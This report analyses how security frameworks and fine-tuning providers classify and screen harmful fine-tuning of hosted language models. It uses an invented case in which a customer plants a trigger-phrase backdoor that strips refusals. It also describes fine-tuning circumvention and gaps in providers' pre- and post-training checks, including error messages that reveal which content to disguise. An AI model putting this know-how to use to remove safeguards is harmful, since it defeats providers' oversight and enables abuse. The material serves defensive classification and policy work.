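A provider that discovers a weakened model may have the file, the account history and its own test results, and still not know why the customer uploaded the data. It can defend the label "harmful fine-tuning", meaning fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety behaviour whether or not anyone intended it, by comparing the base model and the fine-tuned copy on the same prompts. Calling the case "poisoning" also requires evidence that an adversary controlled some of the data, and calling it "misuse" requires evidence of what the customer wanted or knowingly did. "Accident" is also a claim about intent, and the provider can't establish it from the file, because a hostile customer who chose the Alpaca dataset for its side effect on safety would upload the same file as an honest one.

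"Harmful" can describe either the data or the result, so it helps to say which. The Alpaca data is harmless, but fine-tuning on it had a harmful result. The reverse also happens. When Nguyen and colleagues applied their defence to the file with 200 harmful examples, only 1.24% of answers were flagged.

Evidence about intent has to come from outside the file. The provider can ask where the examples came from and check whether other customers who trained on the same public dataset had the same problem. It can also look at how the customer uses the model. In the invented case from the previous section, a provider that found the fifty harmful examples on Monday could not have known whether the customer had written them or a contractor had secretly added them. The label "harmful data, source unknown" would have been accurate that day. Once the customer sent the phishing e-mails on Friday, the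 provider had good grounds to call it misuse.

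## How security frameworks class harmful fine-tuning through an API

By Friday in the invented case, the provider had good grounds to call the run misuse. Its security team might then want to classify the incident using a published catalogue of attacks, so that it can compare the case with others and look up defences. NIST's taxonomy comes closest to naming the case, but it has several relevant headings that don't fit together well. With the other catalogues below, readers have to infer at least part of the classification.

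### Where fine-tuning appears in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI first by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals also apply to predictive systems: making the system unavailable, making it perform wrongly (an integrity violation), and extracting private information. The fourth, misuse, applies only to generative AI. A diagram links each goal to the capabilities an attacker needs and the attacks that use them. They then also sort attacks by stage and by the attacker's knowledge.

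Vassilev and colleagues list model control among attackers' capabilities. They define it as the ability to change a model's parameters, "such as through public fine-tuning APIs or openly accessible model weights". Attackers use it, they write, for model poisoning and for fine-tuning circumvention, which removes refusals or other safety measures built into the model. With little need for inference, this covers a hostile customer who uses a public API to fine-tune away a model's refusals.

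It also groups two different kinds of attacker together. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can edit them directly, write the training code and run it for as long as they like. A customer of a hosted service can only choose training examples and a few settings, which is a weak form of control. NIST's separate entry for knowledge helps distinguish the two. It ranges from white-box attackers, who know everything about a system, to black-box attackers, who know almost nothing. A hosted customer knows its own training file but not the weights, so it belongs somewhere in between, while someone with the downloaded weights is much closer to the white-box end.

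A hostile customer also has training data control, one of the attacker capabilities NIST lists. Vassilev and colleagues describe this in the main text as control of "a subset of the training data", and in the glossary as control of some or all of it. Both descriptions can fit a hosted run, because the customer supplies the whole file for the fine-tuning job, but that file is a tiny part of all the data the model has been trained on.

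Because the attack involves two capabilities, it can have several names. It fits the glossary's definition of data poisoning because an adversary controls part of the training data. Whether an ordinary hosted run can also be model poisoning depends on which glossary entry is used. The entry on model poisoning covers any poisoning attack that works through model control, which includes this one. The general entry on poisoning describes model poisoning as "modifying the training process itself", which a customer who only uploads a file doesn't do. A Tinker customer, who writes the training loop, comes much closer.

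"Fine-tuning circumvention" is the better name when the customer wants to remove refusals, because it identifies both the method and what the model lost. The invented job is slightly harder to classify because its fifty bad examples removed refusals only for prompts that contained an odd phrase, which also makes it a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe almost the same thing in their discussion of data poisoning, where a planted word or phrase works as a universal jailbreak. Someone recording the job could reasonably call it both fine-tuning circumvention and a backdoor.

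### What each NIST heading implies

Vassilev and colleagues focus their discussion of training-stage attacks on where data and models come from. They warn about text that developers copy from public websites, and about models that third parties have trained or fine-tuned and that other people then build into their products. In the second case, the person doing the fine-tuning can be the attacker, but the victim is whoever uses the model next. A customer who orders a harmful copy of a model and keeps it for private use has no such victim, and nothing in that discussion would lead an investigator to the customer's account.

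The list of capabilities connects fine-tuning APIs to model poisoning, but the section on model poisoning has the same limitation. It describes an attacker who offers other developers a maliciously designed model, with a backdoor that may survive the developers' own fine-tuning. That covers a hostile customer who puts the fine-tuned model into a public app, but not one who uses it privately to write phishing e-mails.

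The misuse heading fits much better than "poisoning". Vassilev and colleagues define the goal of misuse as an attempt to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use". Their examples of restrictions are system prompts (standing instructions that a developer gives the model) and training for safety. Under this definition, the wronged party is the system's owner and the attacker is the person evading the owner's rules, which the word "poisoning" left unclear. The definition also groups the hostile customer with the ordinary jailbreaker, since both want answers that the owner has tried to prevent. The jailbreaker has to repeat the trick in each new conversation, while the customer pays once for a copy of the model that keeps the change.

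The definition also leaves out an honest customer who weakens a chatbot by accident while training it on Alpaca, because that customer isn't deliberately circumventing anything. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that arise from design or implementation flaws when no adversary is involved, so the accident falls outside their taxonomy. That limit is sensible for a work on attacks, but a provider that used only NIST's headings would have no heading for the accident, even if it had one for a hostile customer who uploaded the same file.

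NIST fairly recently renamed its "abuse" class "misuse". In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, Vassilev explained that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards. According to the article, the change grouped jailbreaks, data poisoning and fine-tuning circumvention under misuse.

*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides for a forum in spring 2025, however, lists the poisoning of fine-tuning as a training-time attack under integrity violations rather than misuse. This need not contradict the diagram by Vassilev and colleagues, which lists some attacks several times because the same method can serve different goals. An outsider who tampers with an honest customer's file may want the model to give that customer's users bad answers, which is an integrity violation, while a customer who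 uses the same method to get forbidden answers for itself is misusing the model.

### The missing number

The 2025 edition has an index that gives attacks identifying numbers. Vassilev said its purposes include letting people refer precisely to an attack and its mitigations, and helping companies build products that check compliance. For those uses, a missing number matters more than an awkward sentence in the text.

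Under misuse, the index has one attack, prompt injection. Fine-tuning circumvention has no number there or under any other goal, although the diagram puts it under misuse. Someone who had to enter a code for the invented job would have these choices:

- NISTAML.04, the code for misuse as a whole, which is correct but doesn't record that the attacker used fine-tuning.
- NISTAML.013, data poisoning, which records the method. For generative AI, the index lists it under availability and integrity but not under misuse.
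- NISTAML.023, backdoor poisoning, which suits the odd phrase but appears under integrity and privacy.
- NISTAML.051, model poisoning, which the index treats as a supply chain attack.
- NISTAML.018, prompt injection, which is under misuse but is the wrong attack. It exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to trusted instructions in a prompt, and the customer's upload contains training examples.

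A sixth number, NISTAML.037, is easy to choose by mistake because Vassilev and colleagues attach it to the passage that places fine-tuning in the training stage. Their index lists it as "Training Data Attacks," under privacy compromises. Attackers can use fine-tuning to extract private data, but the customer in the invented case wanted phishing e-mails, so the number does not fit.

The best available record is probably NISTAML.04 with the note "fine-tuning circumvention." A person can easily add that note by hand, but users of a product that accepts only the ID numbers would probably choose data poisoning if they cared more about the method, or prompt injection if they cared more about the goal.

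The index probably leaves fine-tuning circumvention out of misuse because it is unfinished, not because of a decision that the attack doesn't count as misuse. It also lacks NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, which appear in the text beside attacks on availability. The omission could also be explained if the index covered only attacks whose mitigations the text discusses, since fine-tuning circumvention has no section of its own and its glossary entry refers to a single page. But the index also leaves data poisoning out of misuse, even though the text has a section on it that includes mitigations.

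NIST has not filled the gap since. It planned to update the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues every year (NIST, 2025), but its publication page lists no later edition. The page records a corrected file of 1 April 2025, which updated the authors' affiliations and improved the figures' alt text. On 3 June 2025 NIST added that it had found an error on page x, which it would correct in a future update. Page x is the first page of the index, and the misuse entry is on the next page, so the error is not in that entry.

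### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) instead groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal. MITRE is an American non-profit that does research for the government, and ATLAS is its regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Version 2026.07 has sixteen of these goals, called tactics, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. The techniques are the methods for achieving them. ATLAS does not divide the tactics into training and deployment, so it does not directly address whether a hosted run belongs to one stage or both.

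The invented job involves several of MITRE's tactics. Opening an account falls under Resource Development, since accounts are among the resources an attacker acquires. Reaching the model through a public API falls under AI Model Access. Uploading the file and starting the run belong to AI Attack Staging, which includes "poisoning the target model". Under this description, the run is preparation for a later attack. Under NIST's term "training-time attack", the run is itself the attack. A customer who trains a copy on Monday and sends phishing e-mails on Friday would see the plan more as MITRE describes it.

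Another tactic, Persistence, fits harmful fine-tuning less closely. It covers ways attackers keep access to a system when something might cut it off, and MITRE mentions poisoned data and manipulated models as things they leave behind. The fine-tuned copy stays available, but the customer has it because the provider offers fine-tuned models as a service, so it isn't much like an intruder's foothold.

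MITRE's *Poison AI Model* is the technique that best matches harmful fine-tuning through an API. The entry cited here comes from D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, which reproduces the text of ATLAS techniques. It covers attackers who change a model's weights to alter its behaviour, and it lists "further fine-tuning the model" as one method. It doesn't mention an API or a paying customer, so the reader has to infer that it includes customers who fine-tune a model through an API for harmful purposes.

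The effects MITRE describes for a poisoned generative model also don't quite fit a model that has lost its refusals. A poisoned model may change on certain topics, concepts or facts, or may get worse in general. The Llama model in *Safety at One Shot*, for example, lost nearly all its refusals but almost none of its skill at maths. MITRE writes that the changes "may be" of these kinds, so the entry doesn't exclude a model like this, but someone looking for a drop in performance would probably miss it.

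MITRE's *Poison Training Data* fits harmful uploads less well than its name suggests. It covers attackers who alter a dataset or its labels to plant a weakness that an input with a backdoor trigger later activates. That describes the invented job, where the odd phrase is the trigger, but not Qi and colleagues' ten harmful examples, which removed refusals without any trigger.

A bigger difficulty is how the data arrives. According to MITRE, poisoned data can come through a compromised supply chain or from an attacker who has already gained initial access to the system. A hostile customer hasn't broken into the provider's systems, and it is hard to call the customer a supplier when the provider is the one selling the service. Opening an account could arguably count as initial access, since MITRE defines that tactic broadly as trying to gain access to the AI system. But MITRE also describes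 attackers gaining a "foothold", which sounds more like intrusion.

An attacker in ATLAS can be an ordinary account holder. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps a copy of an older ATLAS entry in which attackers reach a model through "legitimate access to the inference API". They can use this access to learn about the model, prepare an attack or send it harmful input. But an inference API takes prompts and returns answers, and a request to start a training job goes to a different part of the service.

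ATLAS may still use lifecycle stages to classify defences. PromptRiskDB, a website that collects ATLAS entries, lists code signing as a mitigation for Poison AI Model and labels it "Deployment". Code signing adds a digital signature that shows who produced a file. If the site has copied MITRE's data accurately, one attack can have defences at several stages without itself belonging to any of them. Code signing would do little in the invented case, because the provider really did produce the harmful copy and the signature would be genuine.

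### Poisoned data that reaches an honest customer

MITRE describes the customer as a victim in more detail than as an attacker. In its *Data* entry, an attacker corrupts a large public dataset that an AI project relies on, or targets a private one through the outside labelling service that prepares it. The second case is very similar to that of the contractor who tampers with a customer's training file. The *Publish Poisoned Datasets* entry covers an attacker who releases a new poisoned dataset, or a poisoned version of an existing one, and waits for it to reach someone's system. An honest customer could download either and upload it to a provider without knowing it was poisoned.

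The ID numbers of these entries may change. D3FEND lists published poisoned datasets under AML.T0019, but *Data poisoning*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, gives AML.T0115 for publishing poisoned datasets, models or agent tools. MITRE may have merged or replaced the older entry. Incident reports that cite an ATLAS number should therefore also give the version and the technique's name.

None of these data entries includes a customer who poisons the file on purpose, probably because MITRE writes for an organisation defending "your AI systems" and describes attackers who reach those systems from outside or through suppliers. That description fits a company that trains its own malware detector, but in a hosted run the provider trains the model at the attacker's request, and the attacker is also the model's intended user.

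The gap could lead a provider to choose the wrong defence. For poisoned web data, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, so that people who download it can check that it hasn't been changed. This would help an honest customer whose download had been hijacked, but it wouldn't stop a hostile customer, because the harmful file they wrote reaches the provider unaltered.

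### OWASP, MIT and Google

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has two relevant catalogues. Its Top 10 for LLM applications lists risks rather than stages. The 2025 edition's entry on data and model poisoning includes tampering with fine-tuning data. The contents of a hostile customer's file fit this entry, although "poisoning" may again suggest the wrong victim.

The OWASP AI Exchange groups threats as development-time, input or runtime. Harmful fine-tuning through an API fits best under development-time threats, because the harmful examples work by changing the model's parameters, whereas a harmful input such as a jailbreak prompt acts on a finished model. It also resembles input and runtime threats, since the file arrives through an interface open to customers and the provider's live service handles the request.

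The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from many earlier frameworks, has a timing field that separates risks before deployment from risks after it. Having two models in a hosted run causes the most difficulty here, because the harmful training happens after the base model is deployed but before the copy is, and a single entry can't show both. The repository also records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, and whether the cause was intentional. Those fields are easy to fill in for the invented job, and the intent field can also record an honest customer's accident, which falls outside NIST's taxonomy.

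Google's SAIF Risk Map avoids this problem because it lists the introduction of a risk separately from its exposure. The nearest risk on the map is data poisoning, which the upload on Monday introduces and the phishing e-mails on Friday expose. Google's division of responsibility is harder to apply. It makes model creators responsible for preventing data poisoning, but in a hosted run the creator could be the provider, who runs the training, or the customer, who chooses the data and orders the new model. The provider has to count as the creator here, because otherwise the attacker would be responsible for preventing the attack.

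### The placements compared

| Framework and version | Type of stage axis | Where a hostile customer's run goes | Explicit or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 (Vassilev and colleagues) | Training or deployment, as one dimension of several | Training stage, model control, misuse | Explicit for the API and the removal of refusals; no number in the index |
| ATLAS 2026.07 (MITRE) | None among the tactics, which follow the attacker's aims | Poison AI Model, as part of attack staging | Explicit for fine-tuning; inferred for the customer |
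| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, 2025 | None; a list of risks | Data and model poisoning | Inferred |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Development time, input or runtime | Development time | Inferred |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Before or after deployment | Before, for the copy; after, for the base model | Inferred |
| Google's SAIF Risk Map | Where a risk is introduced, exposed and mitigated | Data poisoning, introduced with the upload | Inferred |

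Frameworks with a category for training or development put harmful fine-tuning there, because the attack works by changing the model's parameters. The exception is the timing field in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which separates risks before deployment from risks after it. Fine-tuning through an API happens after the original model is deployed but before the fine-tuned one is, so the answer depends on which model the person filling in the field has in mind.

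The entries that explicitly cover harmful fine-tuning through an API are those that describe what an attacker can do. NIST's list of capabilities includes changing a model's parameters, and a public fine-tuning API is plainly one way to do that, whether the person using it is an intruder, a supplier or a customer. MITRE's Poison AI Model entry similarly lists methods of changing a model. Entries based on how bad data gets into an organisation fit this case less well, because they were designed around outsiders and suppliers. A framework could fix most of this problem by adding "uploaded by a customer" to its list of routes.

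### How a framework's authors could reply

The authors could fairly object that nobody meant the division between training and deployment to do all this work. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions, of which the stage is one, and they describe their taxonomy as a starting point rather than an exhaustive list. Used in full, it gives a good description of the invented job:

- Type of system: generative AI.
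- Stage: training.
- Goal: misuse.
- Capabilities: model control and training data control.
- Knowledge: the attacker knows the fine-tuning file but not the weights.

That answer is more informative than "training-time attack" or "deployment-time attack", and it doesn't require deciding whether the run belongs to one stage or two. An analyst using MITRE's framework could give a similar answer by attaching several tactics and techniques to one incident.

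This reply refutes the charge that the frameworks cannot describe a hosted run, but it is weaker as a defence of how people are likely to use them. Vassilev and colleagues call the split between stages a "major division", and people can easily use the phrase "training-time attack" without giving the other four dimensions. The index makes this more likely because it reduces an attack to a number under a goal, and it has no number for fine-tuning circumvention.

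Even the full description covers only what happened on Monday. On Friday, during the deployment stage, the customer typed the odd phrase into the finished model, which requires query access, another capability in NIST's list. NIST already lists capabilities from both stages for backdoor attacks on predictive systems. A record of the hypothetical job could likewise list training data control and model control for Monday, and query access for Friday.

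## What providers check, and at which point in the run

Only an analyst who knows what happened later can write a record like that. On Monday the provider knows much less and only has to decide whether to let the job continue. Most providers leave this decision to automated tests, but they differ in what they test and what they count as a failure. The table compares Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Thinking Machines and Amazon. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to its own and other companies' models through a platform called Bedrock.

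| Provider | Before training | After training | In use | Name for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Screens the data for harmful content | Tests the model in simulated conversations | Content filters on the deployment | Failed "RAI checks" |
| OpenAI | Screens the file for harmful content | Tests the model in 13 categories | None described | "Unsafe training file", or failed safety checks |
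| Google | None described | Optional quality tests that the customer sets up | None described | None described |
| Amazon | Automated tests of the materials, at a time AWS doesn't state | Automated tests of the model's answers | Classifiers that may cover fine-tuned models | Materials inconsistent with another company's licence terms |
| Thinking Machines (Tinker) | A right to review, with no set test described | The same | The same, unless the customer downloads the weights | Violation of the acceptable use policy |

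"None described" means that no such check appears in the provider's fine-tuning guides. This is weak evidence that the provider doesn't run one, since a company may keep its tests private.

### Microsoft's sequence

Microsoft tests a run twice, before and after training. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, the first test scans the customer's data for violence, sexual material, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails before training starts, and the customer gets a message that the data "failed RAI checks" and a list of the kinds of harm. RAI stands for responsible AI, and Microsoft bases the tests on its internal standard of that name.

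Microsoft runs the second test after training but before the model can be deployed. Its software holds a simulated conversation with the new model and checks the answers for the same four kinds of content. The test measures the rate of harmful answers, so a model can give some and still pass. If it gives too many, Microsoft tells the customer that the model can't be deployed, names the categories, and suggests reviewing the data and submitting the job again. This message helps an honest customer fix a flawed file, but a hostile customer learns from it which kinds of content to disguise.

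Customers pay nothing for a job that fails either test. They can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters elsewhere on the platform. None of the four categories covers fraud, so the phishing e-mails in the invented case would fall outside them. OpenAI's 13 categories do include advice on illicit acts.

Microsoft keeps only the verdict of the second test, "deployable or not deployable", and doesn't store the training data as part of the evaluation. This protects confidential files but leaves an investigator very little evidence. In the invented case, Monday's evaluation record would contain only the word "deployable". The uploaded file might still be on the platform, unless the customer had deleted it.

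After a model passes the second test, Microsoft stores it free of charge until the customer deploys it. To do that, someone with the right role must select the model, choose "Deploy" and name the deployment. In the standard case, this starts an hourly hosting charge, which applies whether or not anyone sends a prompt.

The person who deploys a model may not belong to the organisation that trained it. Microsoft lets customers deploy a fine-tuned model in another region, subscription or tenant (usually a separate organisation's account). Deploying to another tenant requires permissions in both tenants. An investigator who starts from the deployment might therefore have to go to a different organisation for the training file.

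Microsoft uses "deployment" for a step the customer takes after training and testing have finished. This fits the view that a hosted run is a training job whose result someone uses later, and it means the fine-tuned copy is deployed at a definite time.

### Is the model "served immediately"?

By default, a model fine-tuned on Microsoft's hosted service is not served until someone deploys it, which may be months later or never. Automatic deployment shortens the wait, but Microsoft offers it only on request and only for OpenAI's models.

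Deployment is also a separate step at Amazon. When a base model enters what AWS calls its Legacy state, shortly before retirement, customers can no longer start fine-tuning jobs on it. They can still deploy a copy they fine-tuned earlier, so a copy could first go into service after its base model has closed to new training.

OpenAI has no separate deployment step for customers. Once the job is complete, the customer puts the new model's ID in an ordinary request, "just as you would an OpenAI base model", according to OpenAI. The post-training check still comes first, and OpenAI says that a model that fails it is blocked "from deployment". Here "deployment" evidently means being available for requests. The model becomes available as soon as it passes the check, which can be some time after training ends. In the failed job from Seoul, the model had existed for 41 minutes when the third attempt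 at the check began.

The difference affects when the copy enters NIST's deployment stage, for which being available through an API is enough. OpenAI moves the copy into that stage when it passes the check, whereas at Microsoft the customer does so by deploying it. Two customers could train the same base model on the same file on the same day, and their copies could enter the deployment stage months apart.

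Google comes closer to immediate service, since a finished job comes with a working endpoint. In the sample output in Google Cloud's tuning guide, each checkpoint has one too. A developer's post on a Google forum, *Cannot deploy fine-tuned gemini model*, also describes an endpoint that was in place when training ended, although the poster couldn't work out how to use it. According to Google Cloud's December 2025 overview of Gemini tuning, customers can evaluate the result by looking at the metrics from training or by paying for a service that scores the model's answers. The guide's sample code scores fluency. Neither method is a safety test that the model has to pass before anyone can use it.

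Tinker lets customers query a model immediately after training it. The customer's program calls one function to work out how the parameters should change and another to change them. A further call saves the weights and returns a client for sampling, which means getting answers from the model. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook*, the request for an answer is on the next line of code. The customer can then go back to training, which makes the stages harder to separate than in any of the other services.

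A separate deployment step is more useful for establishing when events happened than for stopping a hostile customer, who can usually deploy the model as well as train it. It works as a safeguard mainly when different people in the same organisation hold the permissions to train and to deploy, for instance when an employee trains a model on a bad file and a manager has to approve its release.

### Amazon and Thinking Machines

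Amazon's checks partly protect other companies. Bedrock customers can fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, subject to Anthropic's terms. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* includes an error message for jobs that automated tests have flagged as "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms". AWS advises customers who get this error to remove any data that conflicts with Anthropic's usage policies, and to contact support if the problem continues. AWS's *Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning* explains each field of the request but doesn't mention content screening, so some customers may first learn of it from the error.

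AWS also tests the model's responses. In a June 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS warned that it might bill customers for fine-tuning jobs that failed because of those responses. An honest customer with a borderline dataset would therefore risk paying for a failed job at Amazon, a risk that Microsoft's policy removes.

The same version said that AWS may run classifiers, programs that label text by type of harm, on prompts and answers while models are in use, including fine-tuned models. No person reads the text. AWS looks for recurring patterns in the classifiers' results and may pass these figures, but not the text, to the company that made the model. If it suspects a violation, it asks the customer for information by e-mail, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't reply or won't comply. A later version for its European Sovereign Cloud mentions neither fine-tuned models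 nor charges for failed jobs. In it, AWS says more generally that it may use automated detection, and that it keeps some or all of the traffic to certain named models for up to 30 days. The change in wording may reflect a change in practice, a difference between regions or just a shorter text.

Amazon has a similar arrangement for Nova Forge, its programme for building customised Nova models. When a customer deploys one on SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning platform, automated classifiers check for harmful content, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

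Thinking Machines Lab relies on its contract. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) gives the company "the right (but not the obligation) to monitor" how customers use the service and what they upload, by software or by hand. The company can remove content and suspend access at once if a customer violates its acceptable use policy. Customers are responsible for their datasets, and the company disclaims liability for the models they create.

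Thinking Machines Lab may let customers download the weights of certain open-weight models, along with any changes they have made to them. This is unusual for a hosted run, and it also limits monitoring in a way that doesn't apply to the other services. After the download, Thinking Machines can't see the prompts or switch the model off, so it has to make any technical checks beforehand.

### What the providers call the problem

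Each of these failure messages describes a rule that the data or the model has broken. Microsoft reports a failed responsible AI check, AWS reports a conflict with licence terms, and OpenAI reports an "unsafe training file", in wording that a customer copied into *Fine-tuning blocked*. None of the providers accuses the customer of an attack, and the messages don't show who wrote the examples or why.

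OpenAI's full message gives two possible grounds for rejecting a file: it has too many examples that violate the company's usage policies, or "it attempts to create model outputs" that violate them. The second ground concerns what training on the file would produce, so a file of innocent-looking examples could in principle fail on it. The word "attempts" also suggests a purpose, though an automated system can only infer one from the examples.

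Among these documents, a clause in Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) comes closest to NIST's definition of fine-tuning circumvention. The policy covers weights that the company makes available, including modified versions, and forbids attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures" in them in order to engage in prohibited conduct or generate prohibited content. On one reading, a customer who trained away a model's refusals and then did nothing with the model would not have broken this rule, because the rule has a condition about prohibited conduct or content that NIST's definition lacks.

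### Honest customers whose jobs fail

Three customers have said their fine-tuning jobs were wrongly rejected. Their individual reports aren't enough to establish how often this happens, and the complaints can't be checked because the datasets aren't public.

The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had checked their file with OpenAI's own moderation model, using a threshold of 0.001, low enough to flag text it scored as almost certainly harmless. The file passed, but OpenAI rejected it for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model the customer tried. A second user complained of spending time and money on a dataset "only to have the same data set blocked a month later". The moderation model labels one text at a time, so it could have missed something that OpenAI's screening found in the file as a whole. It could equally have been right that the file was harmless, and the customer had no way to tell which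 was the case.

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a dataset passed OpenAI's post-training check once, but the same dataset later failed with the same base model, random seed and settings. The examples paired questions about data analysis with lists of steps and were not obviously dangerous. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this and that rejected jobs might need a day or two before a retry, but the thread doesn't make clear whether that person worked for OpenAI. Two training runs on the same data can differ slightly, but a change in the test seems more likely to have caused the failure. Because the test may change, a record that a model passed is incomplete without the date.

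In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025), a Microsoft customer, wrote that the flagged violent examples were essential to a classifier her organisation was building. The error message listed "violence (70)", apparently a count of lines, and also named the validation file. The examples in that file are used to measure the model's progress, not to train it, so they could not have weakened its refusals.

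Ayala's organisation already had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on its deployed models, and she asked whether that approval could also cover the check before training. Under Microsoft's rules it can't, because the evaluation thresholds are fixed and don't depend on a customer's filters. Microsoft therefore allowed the organisation to use violent content with a deployed model but not in a training job. This is awkward for the customer, but it is consistent with treating training and deployment as separate activities with separate permissions.

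### OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the service in stages:

- 7 May 2026: organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one.
- 2 July 2026: so did organisations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- 6 January 2027: the remaining active customers can no longer start new jobs.
- 14 January 2027: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, and so do the fine-tuned copies of them.

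The July rule measured activity by use, not training. Continuing to query a single old model would have been enough to keep access, but a customer who had trained several models that spring and left them idle would have lost it.

OpenAI states that fine-tuned models follow the shutdown schedule of their base models, so the shutdown date determines when they stop working. The same page confusingly says that fine-tuned models will keep working until their base model is "deprecated", although it defines a deprecated model as one that still works and has a retirement date.

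The two January dates are close together for those four models, so a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.1 from a job started on 5 January would last nine days at most. OpenAI gave three months' notice of these shutdowns, although its general policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but doesn't say whether this includes fine-tuned copies.

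OpenAI gives no reason for closing the service, either in the timetable or in the part of its e-mail to customers quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Developers guess at the reason in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. Without a stated reason, the closure is not evidence that OpenAI considered fine-tuning too dangerous to offer or that its checks had failed.

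Once OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs, it will have no more customer files to screen under this service and no newly fine-tuned models to test. Until the base models shut down, it can control the existing fine-tuned models only by monitoring how customers use them or by withdrawing a model.

### Who still offers hosted fine-tuning

Customers who want to fine-tune OpenAI's models can still go to Microsoft. In May 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the three GPT-4.1 models for supervised runs, some of them for preference runs too, and o4-mini for reinforcement runs. It offered reinforcement runs on GPT-5 to selected customers in a private preview. It also listed four open-weight models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Microsoft said it was the only provider of fine-tuning for the two GPT-4o models from April 2026, and it limited this extended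 service to existing customers. Microsoft (2026) was still expanding its fine-tuning service that month, making o4-mini training available from at least 13 regions at lower prices.

Google lets customers fine-tune a fairly recent model. The sample code in its July 2026 guide fine-tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the overview from December 2025 covered versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Google also offers tuning for open-weight models, including a version of Gemma 4, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

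Most of the models on Amazon's July 2026 list are its own. They include Nova 2 Lite, the earlier Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, image-generation models, and a model that turns text and images into numerical representations for search. The list also includes Claude 3 Haiku.

Loops, a service from the AI model hosting company Baseten, lets customers control individual training steps, as Tinker does. It has functions for running a training step, saving the weights and getting answers from the current version of the model. A sampler paired with each training run produces those answers, and closing the run also closes the sampler.

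## Fine-tuning as a stage of its own, and whether the label shows where to defend

Customers of Tinker and Loops can switch between training a model and getting answers from it many times in one session, so "training" and "deployment" each describe only part of what they do. Many researchers avoid choosing either label by treating fine-tuning as a separate stage between training the original model and using the fine-tuned one.

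*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, is a typical example. It places fine-tuning attacks in an "adaptation stage after training", separate from attacks on pre-training and on deployed models. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise treat alignment and fine-tuning as one of their eight stages, where alignment means training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They call it "both a defense and a target", because further training can remove the refusals that earlier training put in.

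Both of these stages include the safety training that a developer gives its own model before release, using data it chooses, and the fine-tuning that a customer orders months later with the customer's own choice of data. Someone who knows only that an attack happened at the adaptation stage therefore can't tell whether it involved the developer's training or a customer's.

### Before, during and after a single run

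In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues build their scheme around one fine-tuning run. Before tuning, someone chooses a starting model, which its developer may already have strengthened against attack. During tuning, the parameters change. After tuning, people merge the tuned model with others, share it or deploy it. The survey leaves out attacks that use only prompts and mentions the poisoning of pre-training data only as background.

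Li and colleagues describe four kinds of access an attacker might have: to the training data, to the model's weights, to a site where people share adapters, or to a fine-tuning service that accepts uploads and returns answers. A hostile customer of a hosted service has the last kind. Li and colleagues put attacks through such a service in the middle phase, along with attacks in which an outsider slips bad examples into an honest customer's data. The phase therefore shows when an attack happens but not whether the customer is the attacker or the victim.

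One attack in the middle phase barely changes the model's parameters. Labunets and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, used the error figures that a fine-tuning service reports to improve prompts for attacking Google's Gemini models. The prompts worked on models in ordinary use, and Google responded by limiting some of the training settings available to customers. Li and colleagues define a fine-tuning attack as one that makes a model misbehave after an update to its parameters. That definition doesn't fit this attack, so they evidently classified it by the service the attacker used.

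The phases are defined relative to the fine-tuning run, not the release of the base model. In the invented case, the upload falls in the middle phase and Friday's phishing e-mails in the phase after it, however long the base model has been on sale. This avoids the problem with the timing field in the MIT AI Risk Repository, but it leaves out whether the base model was in public use at the time, which an investigator may want to know.

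The phases can also repeat. If a customer plants a backdoor during a September run and fine-tunes the resulting model again in October, the backdoor is already in the model when the second run starts.

Wang and Luan also describe an adaptation stage in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, but they sort attacks mainly by whether they start from data or from a model, and which of the two they affect. They class harmful fine-tuning, data poisoning and jailbreak prompts as data-to-model attacks, even though a jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. They group defences against harmful fine-tuning by whether they apply before, during or after tuning.

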